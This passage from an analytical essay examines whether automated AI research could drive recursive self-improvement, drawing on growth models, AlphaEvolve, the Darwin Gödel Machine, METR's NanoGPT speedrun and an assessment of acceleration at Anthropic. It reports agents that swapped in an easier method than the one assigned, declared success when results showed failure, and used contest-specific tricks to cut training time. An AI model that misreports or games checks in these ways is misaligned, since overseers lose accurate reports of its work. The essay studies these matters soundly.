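However, Davidson's way of shortening training runs depends on the standard assumption about scale. On fixed chips, halving the time of a run halves its compute. If *C* = *A* × *T*, doubling *A* exactly makes up for that. Under the extreme formula, once *A* has passed *T*, doubling *A* adds nothing, and the shorter run produces a model with a quarter of the capability. Developers would then have to choose between quick training runs and full use of their best algorithms.

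### Which limits a new algorithm could loosen

In many of the industries that economists have studied, a better product does little to make the next test easier. A plant breeder with a better variety of wheat still has to wait for the next one to grow. AI research is different, which favours Yudkowsky. As Eth and Davidson observe in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, algorithmic improvements have historically made both experiments and training runs more efficient. A rewritten learning algorithm can therefore directly loosen the limit on experiments, as long as experiments on models of a given capability remain informative. If the models tested must instead improve along with the leading model, an ordinary gain in efficiency doesn't help. Researchers would need algorithms whose behaviour in small runs reliably predicts their behaviour in large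 ones.

The need for large runs comes from the particular algorithms used, so a different algorithm could remove it. The human brain suggests that such an algorithm is possible in principle, if a lifetime of learning really takes only about 10<sup>24</sup> operations. But the brain's example doesn't show how many experiments it would take to find one.

The delay from retraining could disappear if a model could keep learning while in use by updating its own weights. Cunningham and colleagues mention that an AI system might discover how to do this while pursuing narrower goals. This ability would bring language models much closer to the self-modifying program that Yudkowsky had in mind in 2008. But AI researchers would first have to use the chips they already have to search for a method.

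## Data, judgement and other parts that may hold progress back

Even with plenty of chips, AI might speed up only part of the work. The growth equation represents algorithmic efficiency as a single number, but training a model involves many procedures, and AI is better at improving some of them than others. A feedback loop can therefore be very strong in one part and still stall overall.

### When costs add up

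Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with two algorithms that a developer needs in order to train a model. If their computing costs add up, overall efficiency *A* follows

1/*A* = 1/*A*<sub>1</sub> + 1/*A*<sub>2</sub>

Suppose both efficiencies start at 2, so each algorithm accounts for half the cost and *A* is 1. AI then improves only the second algorithm.

| Improvement in *A*<sub>2</sub> | Overall efficiency *A* | Effect on *A* of a further 1% gain in *A*<sub>2</sub> |
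|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.50% |
| 2-fold | 1.33 | 0.33% |
| 10-fold | 1.82 | 0.09% |
| 100-fold | 1.98 | 0.01% |
| Unlimited | 2 | None |

Even unlimited progress on the second algorithm only doubles *A*, because the first still needs as many resources as before. This is the same arithmetic as the CES formula with equal weights and *ρ* = −1.

Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law, and it applies to whole research projects as well as to programs. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026) warns that if many bottlenecks remain, a hundredfold speed-up in the parts that suit AI would speed up overall progress only slightly. The overall gain depends on how much of the work those parts make up. If they make up half, the project goes about twice as fast. At 90 per cent it goes about 9 times as fast, and at 99 per cent about 50 times.

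The loop may well accelerate at first, because improving the second algorithm raises *A*, and more capable AI then improves that algorithm faster. But one link in the loop, shown in the last column of the table, weakens as the second algorithm improves, so the whole loop weakens as it runs. Suppose research on the second algorithm has diminishing returns with a *β* of 0.5. Under Cunningham and colleagues' condition, *A* accelerates at the start if a 1 per cent rise in *A* makes the second algorithm improve more than 2 per cent faster. Once that algorithm is ten times as good, the same rise in *A* has to make it improve more than 15 per cent faster, and after a hundredfold gain, more than 150 per cent faster. They call this temporary acceleration a growth spurt.

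Progress also comes in a spurt when there is little room for improvement. For example, a kernel (a small program that carries out a basic operation on a chip) that already runs at half the chip's peak speed can at most double in speed. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* makes a similar point about all optimisations that are specific to one hardware configuration or model size. Developers never run out of this work, because the set-up keeps changing, but the possible gains on each set-up are limited.

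Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, apply the idea to the reach of AI agents. They compare possible improvements to apples on a tree, where a robot picks the low ones quickly and cheaply but can't get at the rest. The share of apples left is

*λ*e<sup>−*r*<sub>H</sub>*x*<sub>H</sub> − *r*<sub>A</sub>*x*<sub>A</sub></sup> + (1 − *λ*)e<sup>−*r*<sub>H</sub>*x*<sub>H</sub></sup>

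Here *λ* is the share of improvements that agents can find, *x*<sub>H</sub> and *x*<sub>A</sub> are spending on humans and agents, and *r*<sub>H</sub> and *r*<sub>A</sub> are the rates at which each finds improvements. If *λ* is 0.6, unlimited spending on agents leaves 40 per cent of the improvements undone. Humans then work through those at the same proportional rate as before, so the agents bring a one-time jump but no lasting change of pace. A second agent adds little because it looks for the same easy improvements. The plateau that METR (2026) observed when agents sped up NanoGPT fits this pattern.

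On a loose reading of the evidence, Cunningham and Shetty thought that agents in March 2026 could advance a well-studied algorithm by the equivalent of a week to a month of professional work. Each new generation can find improvements slightly beyond the reach of the last, which should produce a series of jumps. The jumps might look like smooth progress from outside, because companies release models often and human discoveries keep creating new improvements that are easy to find. The series becomes self-sustaining only if each doubling of the agents' reach leads to more than one doubling in the next generation. That depends on how many improvements lie just beyond the agents' current reach, which nobody has counted.

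### Narrow and broad capabilities

AI self-improvement could also continue without stalling while most of the economy lags behind. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to optimise algorithms, from broad ones, which determine what AI adds to economic output. Of the two, only narrow capabilities enter the condition for algorithmic efficiency to keep accelerating on its own. Broad capabilities may accelerate too, but only if better algorithms keep raising them about as strongly as before.

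Cunningham and colleagues expect the first acceleration to come in tasks whose results are easy to check. An agent trying to make a finished model run faster can test an idea in minutes, discard it and try another. It may need a large training run to find out whether a new architecture is better, so it can't make up for a lack of good ideas by trying many. Easy checks also help with training, since developers can reward a model automatically whenever a program confirms its answer. Cunningham and Shetty likewise judge pretraining relatively hard for agents to improve, and prompts and harnesses relatively easy.

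An example from Anthropic shows how much a clear score helps AI agents. *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, describes agents that studied whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Performance had a known floor and ceiling, and two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap between the two in a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of compute. They designed every experiment, but humans had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

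Even a narrow acceleration would affect the world, since it could cover most of programming and large parts of mathematics while work that is harder to check improved slowly. Reed (2026) argues on related grounds in *The Goodhart Singularity* that automating AI research is not enough to produce superintelligence in every domain. But narrow skills may be enough for only some parts of AI research itself. If they can improve kernels but cannot find a better learning algorithm, the loop improves only part of the AI system, and this becomes another case of two algorithms with only one improving.

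### How much of the progress was data

The usual measure of algorithmic efficiency includes gains from better data, because a model trained on better texts needs less computation to reach the same performance. This is why Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls the term "algorithmic progress" a bit of a misnomer. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Millidge, 2025) claims that data explain most of the recent gains.

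Millidge's main example is Qwen3, a Chinese model with practically the same architecture and training set-up as Meta's older Llama 2 but much better results. He credits the difference almost entirely to larger data sets that match what benchmarks measure. Developers used to train mostly on web pages with little filtering. They now add synthetic exercises, answers by paid experts, and training environments that copy real websites for models to practise on. Two data companies, Scale AI and Surge AI, were each earning around $1 billion a year, mostly from large AI developers as far as he could tell.

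Millidge admitted that he had no detailed evidence and proposed to test his view by training old and new architectures on old and new data with the same amount of computation. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* reports a small version of this experiment. It used one public training recipe and one public data set for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on combinations of them, and scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10<sup>19</sup> operations, less than a millionth of what a leading model takes, the newer data had reduced the computation needed by a factor of 12 and the newer recipes by a factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, data account for about two-thirds of the combined reduction.

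The split between the two gains is less clean than these figures imply. If they were independent savings in computation, together they would give a factor of about 44. Dwarkesh Podcast reports a joint improvement of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years, so the savings must overlap a good deal. Small models may also benefit more from clean data, because they have less capacity to waste. Much research on architectures has made very large runs possible, a benefit that a small experiment can't detect. Gundlach and colleagues found that the most important architectural gains grow with scale, which also suggests that small experiments understate them. The experiment supports Millidge for small pretraining runs, but it doesn't show that data matter more at the frontier.

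If he is right, the effect on the loop depends on where the better data come from. Much of the measured gain came from filtering. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt observed that automated researchers could do this kind of work by training on different selections and comparing the results. But most of the data sets in the experiment are selections from the same crawl of the web, and selecting from a fixed stock can bring only limited gains. Cunningham and colleagues also regard filtering pretraining data as a one-time boost. AI could deliver that boost sooner, but the resulting acceleration would be temporary.

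Data for later stages of training look more promising, because AI can generate them. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, an essay from the GPT-4 era, argued that self-improvement would not have a large impact until AI no longer needed human data. It allowed for one way around this: a model could use extra computation to improve its output, and the next model could learn from the result. In mathematics and programming, for example, a model makes many attempts at a problem, a program picks out the correct ones, and training makes such answers more likely. The model can thus learn from answers better than its own average, without human examples. AI could also write new problems and build the environments in which models practise. Cunningham and colleagues think this supply could grow much more easily than the supply of good web text.

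The method works best where a program can check the answer. Somebody has to judge a legal strategy or a choice of research topic, and a model that grades its own work may reinforce its mistakes. A shortage of data is therefore likely to hold back broad capabilities more than narrow ones. Cunningham and colleagues expect a gap between the two and suggest the same reason for it.

Little is known about how much synthetic (AI-made) data can help. Dwarkesh Podcast's experiment left it out, and there are hardly any estimates of what developers spend on data. Ho's 2024 study of algorithmic progress gives some grounds for optimism, since it concluded that most improvements let models get more out of the data they have. Millidge, by contrast, thought that if companies must pay experts to demonstrate one skill after another, their models still lack the core ability to learn that a general intelligence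 would need, and he moved his forecasts somewhat later.

He also found it plausible that spending on data was growing three- to fourfold a year, about as fast as spending on compute. If so, adding data to the estimate of research effort would hardly change *r*. But in a loop that runs without growth in outside inputs, purchases of expert work would stop growing, and AI would have to replace the experts as well as the researchers.

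### Deciding what to try

Anthropic describes research judgement, or "taste", as the main advantage humans still have. It includes choosing problems, deciding which results to trust and recognising dead ends. To measure it, the company took sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers had worked with its AI model, Claude, on open-ended problems, and picked 129 moments where the researcher had taken a detour. Various Claude models received the record up to that point and proposed a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the proposal was better than what the researcher had done. It rated the proposals from the best model of November 2025 better 51 per cent of the time, and those from Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, better 64 per cent of the time.

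Cunningham and colleagues list this among the best evidence for acceleration, but they don't mention how Anthropic chose the moments. In all 129, the human was known to have gone wrong. Anthropic acknowledges that this is not a like-for-like comparison and reports a control in a footnote. In another 127 moments, where the human's next move was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. If research consisted only of these two kinds of moment, the newest model would win more than half of all comparisons only if humans went wrong in more than two-thirds of them.

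That calculation is rough, because both samples are extreme and most decisions presumably fall between them. A random sample of decisions would be more informative. The judge is also less reliable because it shares its training with the models it judges. It knows how the human's choice turned out, but it has much less evidence about the model's choice, which nobody carried out. The comparison between models is sounder, because they were all tested on the same moments, and a rise of 13 points is probably too large to be chance. It shows that Claude got better at noticing a way out of trouble, but choosing a research programme is a much longer-range decision.

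Anthropic argues that AI could speed up progress a great deal without good taste, because ideas such as the Transformer arrive years apart and most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If humans did only the few per cent of the work that sets direction, each of them could steer far more research. The company calls this "compounding acceleration," but under Amdahl's law a fixed human share limits the gain to a single jump. If humans keep 5 per cent of the work and the rest takes no time at all, research goes 20 times as fast. For the pace to keep rising after that, the human share has to keep shrinking, so AI has to acquire judgement after all. Anthropic has already met a mild version of this problem, when human review of code became a bottleneck once Claude was writing most of it.

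*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes an attempt outside the companies to have AI take four machine-learning projects from an idea to a finished paper. Six agents running mainly on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro handled ideas, plans and evaluation, while Anthropic's Claude Code wrote and ran the programs. Three projects failed. The fourth produced a paper about why a method for detecting attempts to bypass a model's safeguards fails. It was one of 48 papers accepted, from 254 submissions, by a conference that required AI first authors.

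Some of the failures were in execution. When one training run hit a time limit after 1 per cent of its steps, the agent replaced the method it was supposed to test with a simpler, more familiar one. Other failures were in judgement. One agent kept testing a hypothesis even though its baseline, the existing method it had rebuilt for comparison, performed 95 per cent below the published level, which made any comparison meaningless. Agents also declared success when the results clearly showed failure.

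Trehan and Chopra acknowledge that their study covered four ideas with few repeated runs, and that they identified the problems by observation, not measurement. The models date from mid-2025, and newer ones are much better at long tasks, so failures of execution may already be less common. The cause they suggest for poor judgement may persist longer. Scientists publish what worked and seldom record why an obvious approach fails, so models have little information about which ideas to avoid.

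That shortage is partly a shortage of data, and AI research may relieve it. A laboratory that runs thousands of agents can automatically record every failed experiment, and the sessions Anthropic analysed are one such record. Developers could train models on these records to predict which experiments are worth running. This training should improve short-range judgement first, because a small experiment produces a result within hours, while the value of a research direction may take years to become clear.

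### Whether the weak points have to go first

A better learning algorithm could remove the shortage of data. If a model needed only a few examples to learn a skill, developers would not have to pay experts for thousands. In Millidge's view, the expensive data make up for a weakness in today's algorithms, and an AI that fixed it would make much of that spending unnecessary. This is the strongest reason to think Yudkowsky's argument holds despite the objection about data.

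Judgement is harder to deal with in this way. Anthropic thinks it unlikely, but considers the possibility, that good judgement can't come from more data and computation and instead requires a new idea, such as an architecture that replaces the Transformer. If it does, AI would need to find a new learning algorithm to acquire the judgement that helps in finding one. Cunningham and Shetty conjecture that agents are good at improving an existing approach and worse at finding very different ones. A new architecture is a very different approach, and it is also expensive to check.

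There are ways out of this circle. Evolution produced the human brain without any judgement, by running an immense number of trials. Laboratories have too few chips to copy that, but moderately good judgement might be enough if it rules out most of the bad experiments. Human researchers could also find the new algorithm while AI does the rest of the work, and the loop could continue from there. A better learning algorithm could therefore fix the shortage of data later, but finding that algorithm requires at least some judgement, from people or from AI.

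Progress made during a stall may also take effect later. In the two-algorithm example, suppose AI has improved the second algorithm a hundredfold, which leaves *A* at 1.98. If somebody then improves the first algorithm a hundredfold too, *A* rises to 100, because the earlier gain, most of which had seemed worthless, now takes full effect. If judgement is the bottleneck, much of the usefulness of weaker AI systems could likewise stay hidden until late, which would give people less warning than Christiano expected. Low ceilings don't have this effect, because a kernel that already runs at full speed has no hidden gains that could appear later.

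## What today's AI systems rewrite in themselves

In 2008 Yudkowsky imagined an AI that could change any part of its own source code, including its learning algorithm. Today's systems can change some parts of themselves, most easily the ones furthest from the learning algorithm. The table sorts the possible changes by their distance from that algorithm.

| Layer | Example of a change | When it takes effect | What it takes to test it |
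|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and surrounding code | A better tool for editing files | At once | A set of tasks for the agent |
| Low-level computing routines | A faster way to multiply matrices on a chip | As soon as a model runs or trains on the new routine | A timing run and a check that the results are still correct |
| Training code and settings | A different schedule for the stages of training | In the next model | A training run, often a small one |
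| Architecture | A new way of connecting the network's units | In the next model | Training runs at several sizes |
| Learning rule | A new optimiser or objective | In the next model | Training runs at several sizes |

The learning algorithm proper is in the last two rows, though training settings shade into it.

*Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) distinguishes self-improvement from ordinary work by what the agent keeps. An agent that repairs a faulty program, or makes one faster, has changed only its output. It has improved itself only if it retains a change to its own tools, structure or weights, reuses that change, and then does later work better than the old version did under comparable conditions. Yudkowsky's windfall test similarly looks at how the process runs after a gain.

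### Prompts and surrounding code

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) describes a coding agent tasked with improving its own code. The agent consisted of a language model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and its harness. The model's weights never changed, but the harness was ordinary Python code, so the agent could edit it like any other software.

The process started with one simple agent that could run commands and edit files. In each round, the system picked a parent from an archive of the agents it had kept. It favoured agents with high scores and few offspring, but never ruled any agent out. The parent examined the logs of its own attempts at programming tasks, proposed a new feature, and wrote that feature into its code to create a new agent. The system then tested the new agent on 10 tasks. If the agent could no longer edit code, the system discarded it, since it could not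 have produced offspring. Otherwise, the system tested it on 50 more tasks. It tested the strongest agents on up to 200.

After 80 rounds over about two weeks, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the tasks it was given from SWE-bench, a benchmark of changes to existing Python projects, compared with 20 per cent for the original agent. A separate run on Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, raised the score from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The new features were sensible but unspectacular. For example, the agent could now view part of a file and replace a single passage, while the original could only view or replace the whole file. It also made several attempts at a task and had a model pick the best one.

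Some of the gain did feed back into further improvement. Zhang and colleagues compared the self-modifying system with a version in which the original agent wrote every modification, so better agents never worked on their successors. That version improved early but soon levelled off, while the self-modifying one kept improving. This is recursive self-improvement in a fairly strict sense, because the agents that were better at programming were also better at making the next agent. The result isn't evidence of acceleration, and Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a longer run would have kept producing gains.

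With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved only 19 per cent of SWE-bench tasks, about the same as with the older model, while the evolved agent solved 59.5 per cent. This suggests that the gains came from better tools, which let the agent use abilities the model probably already had. Such tools can also help later models, but they can't take an agent beyond what its model is able to do. Zhang and colleagues accept this limit and suggest letting the agent rewrite its own training script as a next step. They did not attempt this because training a large model takes so much computation.

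Their system is named after a much older and purely theoretical idea. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, first described in 2003, could rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite would increase its expected utility. The deepest layers would pose no special problem for such a machine, because it could adopt a new learning rule without trying it out if it could prove that the rule was better.

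Zhang and colleagues consider it impossible in practice to prove that most changes to an AI system will help. Even an extra testing tool for a coding agent might help one model and hinder another. Their system therefore relies on experiments, as Darwinian evolution does.

That makes self-modification practical, but the compute needed for each experiment determines which layers an AI can rewrite. A new editing tool can be tested on a few dozen programming tasks, while a new learning rule requires training runs, so the shortage of experimental compute again limits changes to the layer that matters most to Yudkowsky's argument. An experiment's immediate result can also be misleading. At rounds 4 and 56 of the SWE-bench run, a modification lowered the score, but later agents descended from it outperformed all their predecessors. This was possible because the archive kept the lower-scoring agents,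 which a system that accepted only immediate improvements would have discarded.

Zhang and colleagues kept the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive fixed. Researchers have since worked on both the search and these fixed parts. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides the search by the productivity of an agent's whole line of descendants, and Live-SWE-Agent, which builds and alters its own tools while working on a task. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), the agent in two other systems, Gödel Agent and Hyperagents, can also edit the procedure that produces the modifications. This comes closer to Yudkowsky's idea of changing the process of improvement, but it does not change the language model's learning algorithm.

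### Low-level computing routines

AlphaEvolve, a system that Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, mostly improves other programs. Some of those programs help to train Gemini, the family of language models on which AlphaEvolve runs, so its work can reach the model itself. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe how it searches:

1. A person writes an evaluation function, which runs a candidate program and returns one or more scores. The person also supplies a first version of the program, which can be crude, and marks the parts that AlphaEvolve may change.
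2. AlphaEvolve draws a parent program from its database, together with other earlier programs as inspiration, and puts them into a prompt with their scores.
3. A language model proposes an edit to the parent. In the 2025 version, Gemini 2.0 Flash supplied many quick proposals, and the more capable Gemini 2.0 Pro supplied fewer but better ones.
4. AlphaEvolve runs the edited program through tests of increasing difficulty and drops it if it does badly in an early one.
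5. Promising programs go into the database, where they can become parents in later rounds.

*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) adds that only correct programs with high rankings return to the database. AlphaEvolve also keeps the database varied, for instance by evolving separate populations side by side. It can use around 100 hours of computation to evaluate one candidate, and a few thousand proposals are enough for a problem. FunSearch, its predecessor at Google DeepMind, used millions of proposals and needed each evaluation to take no more than 20 minutes.

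AlphaEvolve's best-documented effect on its own model, Gemini, came from speeding up a kernel that multiplies large matrices. Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), reports that the system found a better way to divide the multiplication into smaller pieces, which made the kernel 23 per cent faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent. These figures imply that the kernel accounted for only about 5 per cent of training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than that.

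Every part of the feedback loop already exists. AlphaEvolve shortens Gemini's training, and Novikov and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve produces better results as the underlying model improves. But the loop is weak. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, AI would have to find about 110 successive improvements of 1 per cent a year, or one about every three days, to sustain that pace without human help. A shorter training run also doesn't make a model more capable unless the developer uses the saved computing time for more training or experiments.

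Other changes increased the supply of computation. A scheduling rule discovered by AlphaEvolve recovers an average of 0.7 per cent of Google's worldwide computing resources, and a simplified circuit went into the design of one of Google's AI chips. The time saved for engineers may matter more for the loop. Google DeepMind reported that optimising a kernel took days of automated experiments instead of weeks of expert effort. That directly increases research effort, but only for work in which a program can score every attempt.

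A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a core part of the company's infrastructure and a regular tool in chip design. In two days, the system had found rules for managing a computer's cache, or fast temporary memory, that would previously have taken people months of concerted work. The company gave no new figure for Gemini's training time. Outside Google, the payments firm Klarna used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest Transformer models. Gemini's earlier gain was only 1 per cent, probably because Google's engineers had already put great effort into making it train quickly.

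AlphaEvolve does rewrite one part of its own operation, the instructions in its prompts. A language model suggests these instructions, which evolve alongside the programs in a separate database. Progress was slower when the developers switched this feature off, according to the summary of the tests in Graphcore Research's *AlphaEvolve*. People still decide what counts as an improvement, which can take a lot of work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts who used AlphaEvolve for mathematics spent many months adjusting their specifications before AlphaEvolve reliably produced valid solutions. Often they learned only from the first results which constraints a specification had omitted.

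### Training code and settings

Training code appears to offer larger gains. Anthropic has its models speed up a piece of code that trains an AI model. The speed-up they achieved rose from about threefold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026, which suggests that the models became much better at this kind of engineering.

The 52-fold speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code was as well as on the agent's skill. Code that can run 52 times faster on the same hardware was reaching less than 2 per cent of its attainable speed, and no leading developer would run a training program that wasteful at full scale. The result therefore does not mean that AI can make Anthropic's own training 52 times as fast. It also does not show whether the agent discovered anything, because the model may have applied standard techniques it already knew.

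Mostly routine work can make training many times faster if the code starts out slow, as the NanoGPT speedrun shows. In this public contest, people compete to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold gain. METR (2026) sorted the 77 successive records by how original their ideas were. Shallow and moderate contributions, such as adopting a newly released library, accounted for roughly 21-fold of the gain.

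In July 2026, METR made the problem harder for agents by starting them from record 78, which already trained the model in 85.56 seconds. Each of six models got one run, with 32 chips and up to $10,000 over five days. METR then calculated each model's expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a human would achieve the same improvement. The agent would achieve more than the human on a smaller budget and less on a larger one.

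| Result | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in training time after METR's recheck | About 1.5% | About 1% |
| Expenditure horizon | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| Share of the speed-up that the contest's maintainer would accept | About 60% | About 50% |

The older GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but their gains vanished when METR repeated the measurements. For the three newest models, each doubling of spending brought a roughly constant gain, so returns per dollar fell quickly. METR estimates that each 1 per cent gain costs $2,500 in human labour, so $10,000 of human work would have brought about 4 per cent. After accounting for the maintainer's objections, Opus 4.8 usefully contributed about 0.9 per cent and GPT-5.5 about 0.5 per cent.

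The maintainer objected mainly to brittle tricks. Opus 4.8, for example, stopped training as soon as the model reached the target accuracy, and GPT-5.5 froze part of the network just before the end of training. These changes exploit how the contest defines the finish and would be of little use elsewhere. The maintainer described much of the rest as "mostly fiddling with knobs". GPT-5.5 produced around 650 variants, most of them different combinations of a few settings. But it also rewrote the code that feeds data to the chips after its own logs showed delays, which the maintainer considered the best idea of the batch.

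METR's cost estimate is uncertain. The horizon of Opus 4.8 would fall to $120 if humans could gain 1 per cent for $1,000, and rise to $14,400 if they needed $10,000. The human figure also excludes computation, which made up 70 to 90 per cent of the cost of most agent runs. METR thinks a better set-up would make the agents much cheaper but probably wouldn't raise their largest speed-up. METR didn't test humans and agents working together, who may do better than either alone.

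In Cunningham and Shetty's apple-picking model, an agent's advantage over humans depends on how much work other agents have already done, not on how much humans have done. This could explain part of the poor results, since record 78 already included improvements made by an AI agent. The model also suggests watching whether agents' returns keep falling faster than humans'. If they stopped doing so, the two curves would no longer cross and there would be no expenditure horizon. METR points out that if this happened across all of AI research and development, it would count as full automation by many definitions.

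The study's results for human contributors are a problem for the economists' argument that ideas get harder to find. Over the later records, the training code roughly doubled in speed, yet each further 1 per cent still took about 16 hours of work. In the growth equation, this corresponds to a *β* of about zero, which means no sign of ideas getting harder to find, and the return to research *r* would be very large. METR doubts that the pattern would hold over a wider range. Before record 19, each 1 per cent had cost only about $200, when contributors were still importing techniques whose inventors' time METR did not count. The effort figures are also uncertain, because they come from interviews about six records and a language model's estimates for the rest.

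None of these gains went directly into the agents that found them, because those agents are not trained with NanoGPT's code. But some ideas from the contest, including a change to the learning rule, have reached much larger models.

### Architecture and the learning rule

A human contributor introduced the optimiser Muon in the third NanoGPT record, and developers of much larger language models, including Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, later adopted it. Muon shows that a new learning rule can come out of small experiments and still work at scale, which suggests that AI researchers might be able to find one with few chips. But METR warns that many other tricks from small runs probably won't transfer to larger ones.

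AI agents share credit with humans for four of the 77 records. One agent changed how the network gates its skip connections, which carry signals past some of its layers, so at least a small part of this work concerned architecture. Another found that the software had been ignoring one of its settings, a fault that humans had missed for months. METR rated none of the four as deep, but noted that they looked much like recent human contributions and that four cases are too few to show that agents have shallower ideas than people. The agents' developers did not disclose how many attempts failed or how much direction people gave.

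AlphaEvolve has rewritten a learning procedure itself, but for a narrower task. The procedure searches for faster ways to multiply matrices by gradual numerical adjustment, much as training adjusts a neural network. In 15 edits, AlphaEvolve changed the optimiser, the starting values and the loss function, which measures error. The revised procedure found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers in 48 multiplications, the first improvement on Volker Strassen's 1969 method in that setting. An AI can therefore rewrite a learning rule when a program can check the outcome exactly. But the new rule was not used to train AlphaEvolve's own language model, so it did not improve AlphaEvolve itself.

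Google DeepMind's 2026 list of AlphaEvolve's uses includes advances in neural network building blocks, but the company does not name any of them or claim that Gemini uses one. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research organisation RAND, concludes that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. That conclusion does not rule out smaller contributions, such as a component that an AI found and humans built into their own architecture.

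Research on architectures and learning rules is open-ended, so a speed contest is a poor test of it. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested agents on two research projects instead. The agents did the engineering, but the projects' original researchers rejected both results. Two projects are too few to show how often agents would fail, and researchers may be hard to satisfy on a question they have worked on themselves. Still, the outcome is consistent with the speedrun, where agents easily wrote and ran experiments but rarely had an idea that the maintainer thought worth carrying over to other models.

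Developers have little reason to publish an architecture that gives them an advantage, whether a person or an AI found it, so outsiders might not learn of a breakthrough for some time. Sarma and colleagues note that the leading laboratories do not systematically report how much of their research is automated, how much computation they use for AI-directed experiments, or how much of their models' improvement comes from AI-generated ideas.

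## Whether AI progress has sped up inside the laboratories

Developers now use AI in much of their research, so they have probably become faster. But a laboratory can speed up once without that leading to further speed-ups. Suppose AI assistants let it improve its models by 30 points a year on some scale, up from 15. If the acceleration were self-sustaining, the pace would keep rising; otherwise it would stay at about 30 points a year or fall again. For the first year or so, an observer might not be able to tell which was happening, because the pace would have doubled in both cases.

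### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The best evidence that the pace has risen comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR staff worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The work took about two and a half full-time-equivalent staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR accepted no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly for data analysis.

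Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's text at length. METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and records of algorithmic efficiency, headcount, training compute and spending on AI agents, and interviewed about 15 staff members. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

In return, Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public. METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. The findings did depend on redacted material. METR wrote that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations even for people who could see all of it. Readers therefore have to rely unusually heavily on METR's judgement.

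METR concluded that in October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very uncertain about this estimate and would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

The main public evidence is a set of benchmark scores. Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and Anthropic has its own version, called AECI. METR found that the AECI scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

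That interval covers only the uncertainty within one method of analysis. When METR varied the method, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and it was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations for the 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may understate how good its models were, which would exaggerate the later rise. Alternatively, other developers may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, in which case the estimate based on Anthropic's models alone is better. The choice matters because a rise of 40 per cent is much less remarkable than a doubling.

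These figures cover all progress in capability, including progress from larger training runs. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. If so, all of the extra progress must have come from better software, and software progress must have accelerated by more than the headline figure. The table shows by how much, assuming that half of the earlier progress came from growing compute, as Forethought assumed for the field as a whole.

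| Analysis | Acceleration of all progress | Implied acceleration of software progress |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest of METR's alternatives | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Main estimate, Anthropic only | 1.9 | 2.8 |
| Highest of METR's alternatives | 2.9 | 4.8 |

METR gave several reasons why it might be overstating the acceleration. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the benchmarks consist of tasks that a program or a language model can grade, so they may be a poor guide to "messy" work. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, in which case a return to normal would look like a speed-up. But METR also thought it might be underestimating future progress if AI takes over more of the research.

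### How much of the speed-up AI caused

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent. It thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's share has grown since. Staff told METR that AI mainly assists human researchers and has made few fully autonomous contributions so far. But METR saw some signs that such contributions would soon matter more.

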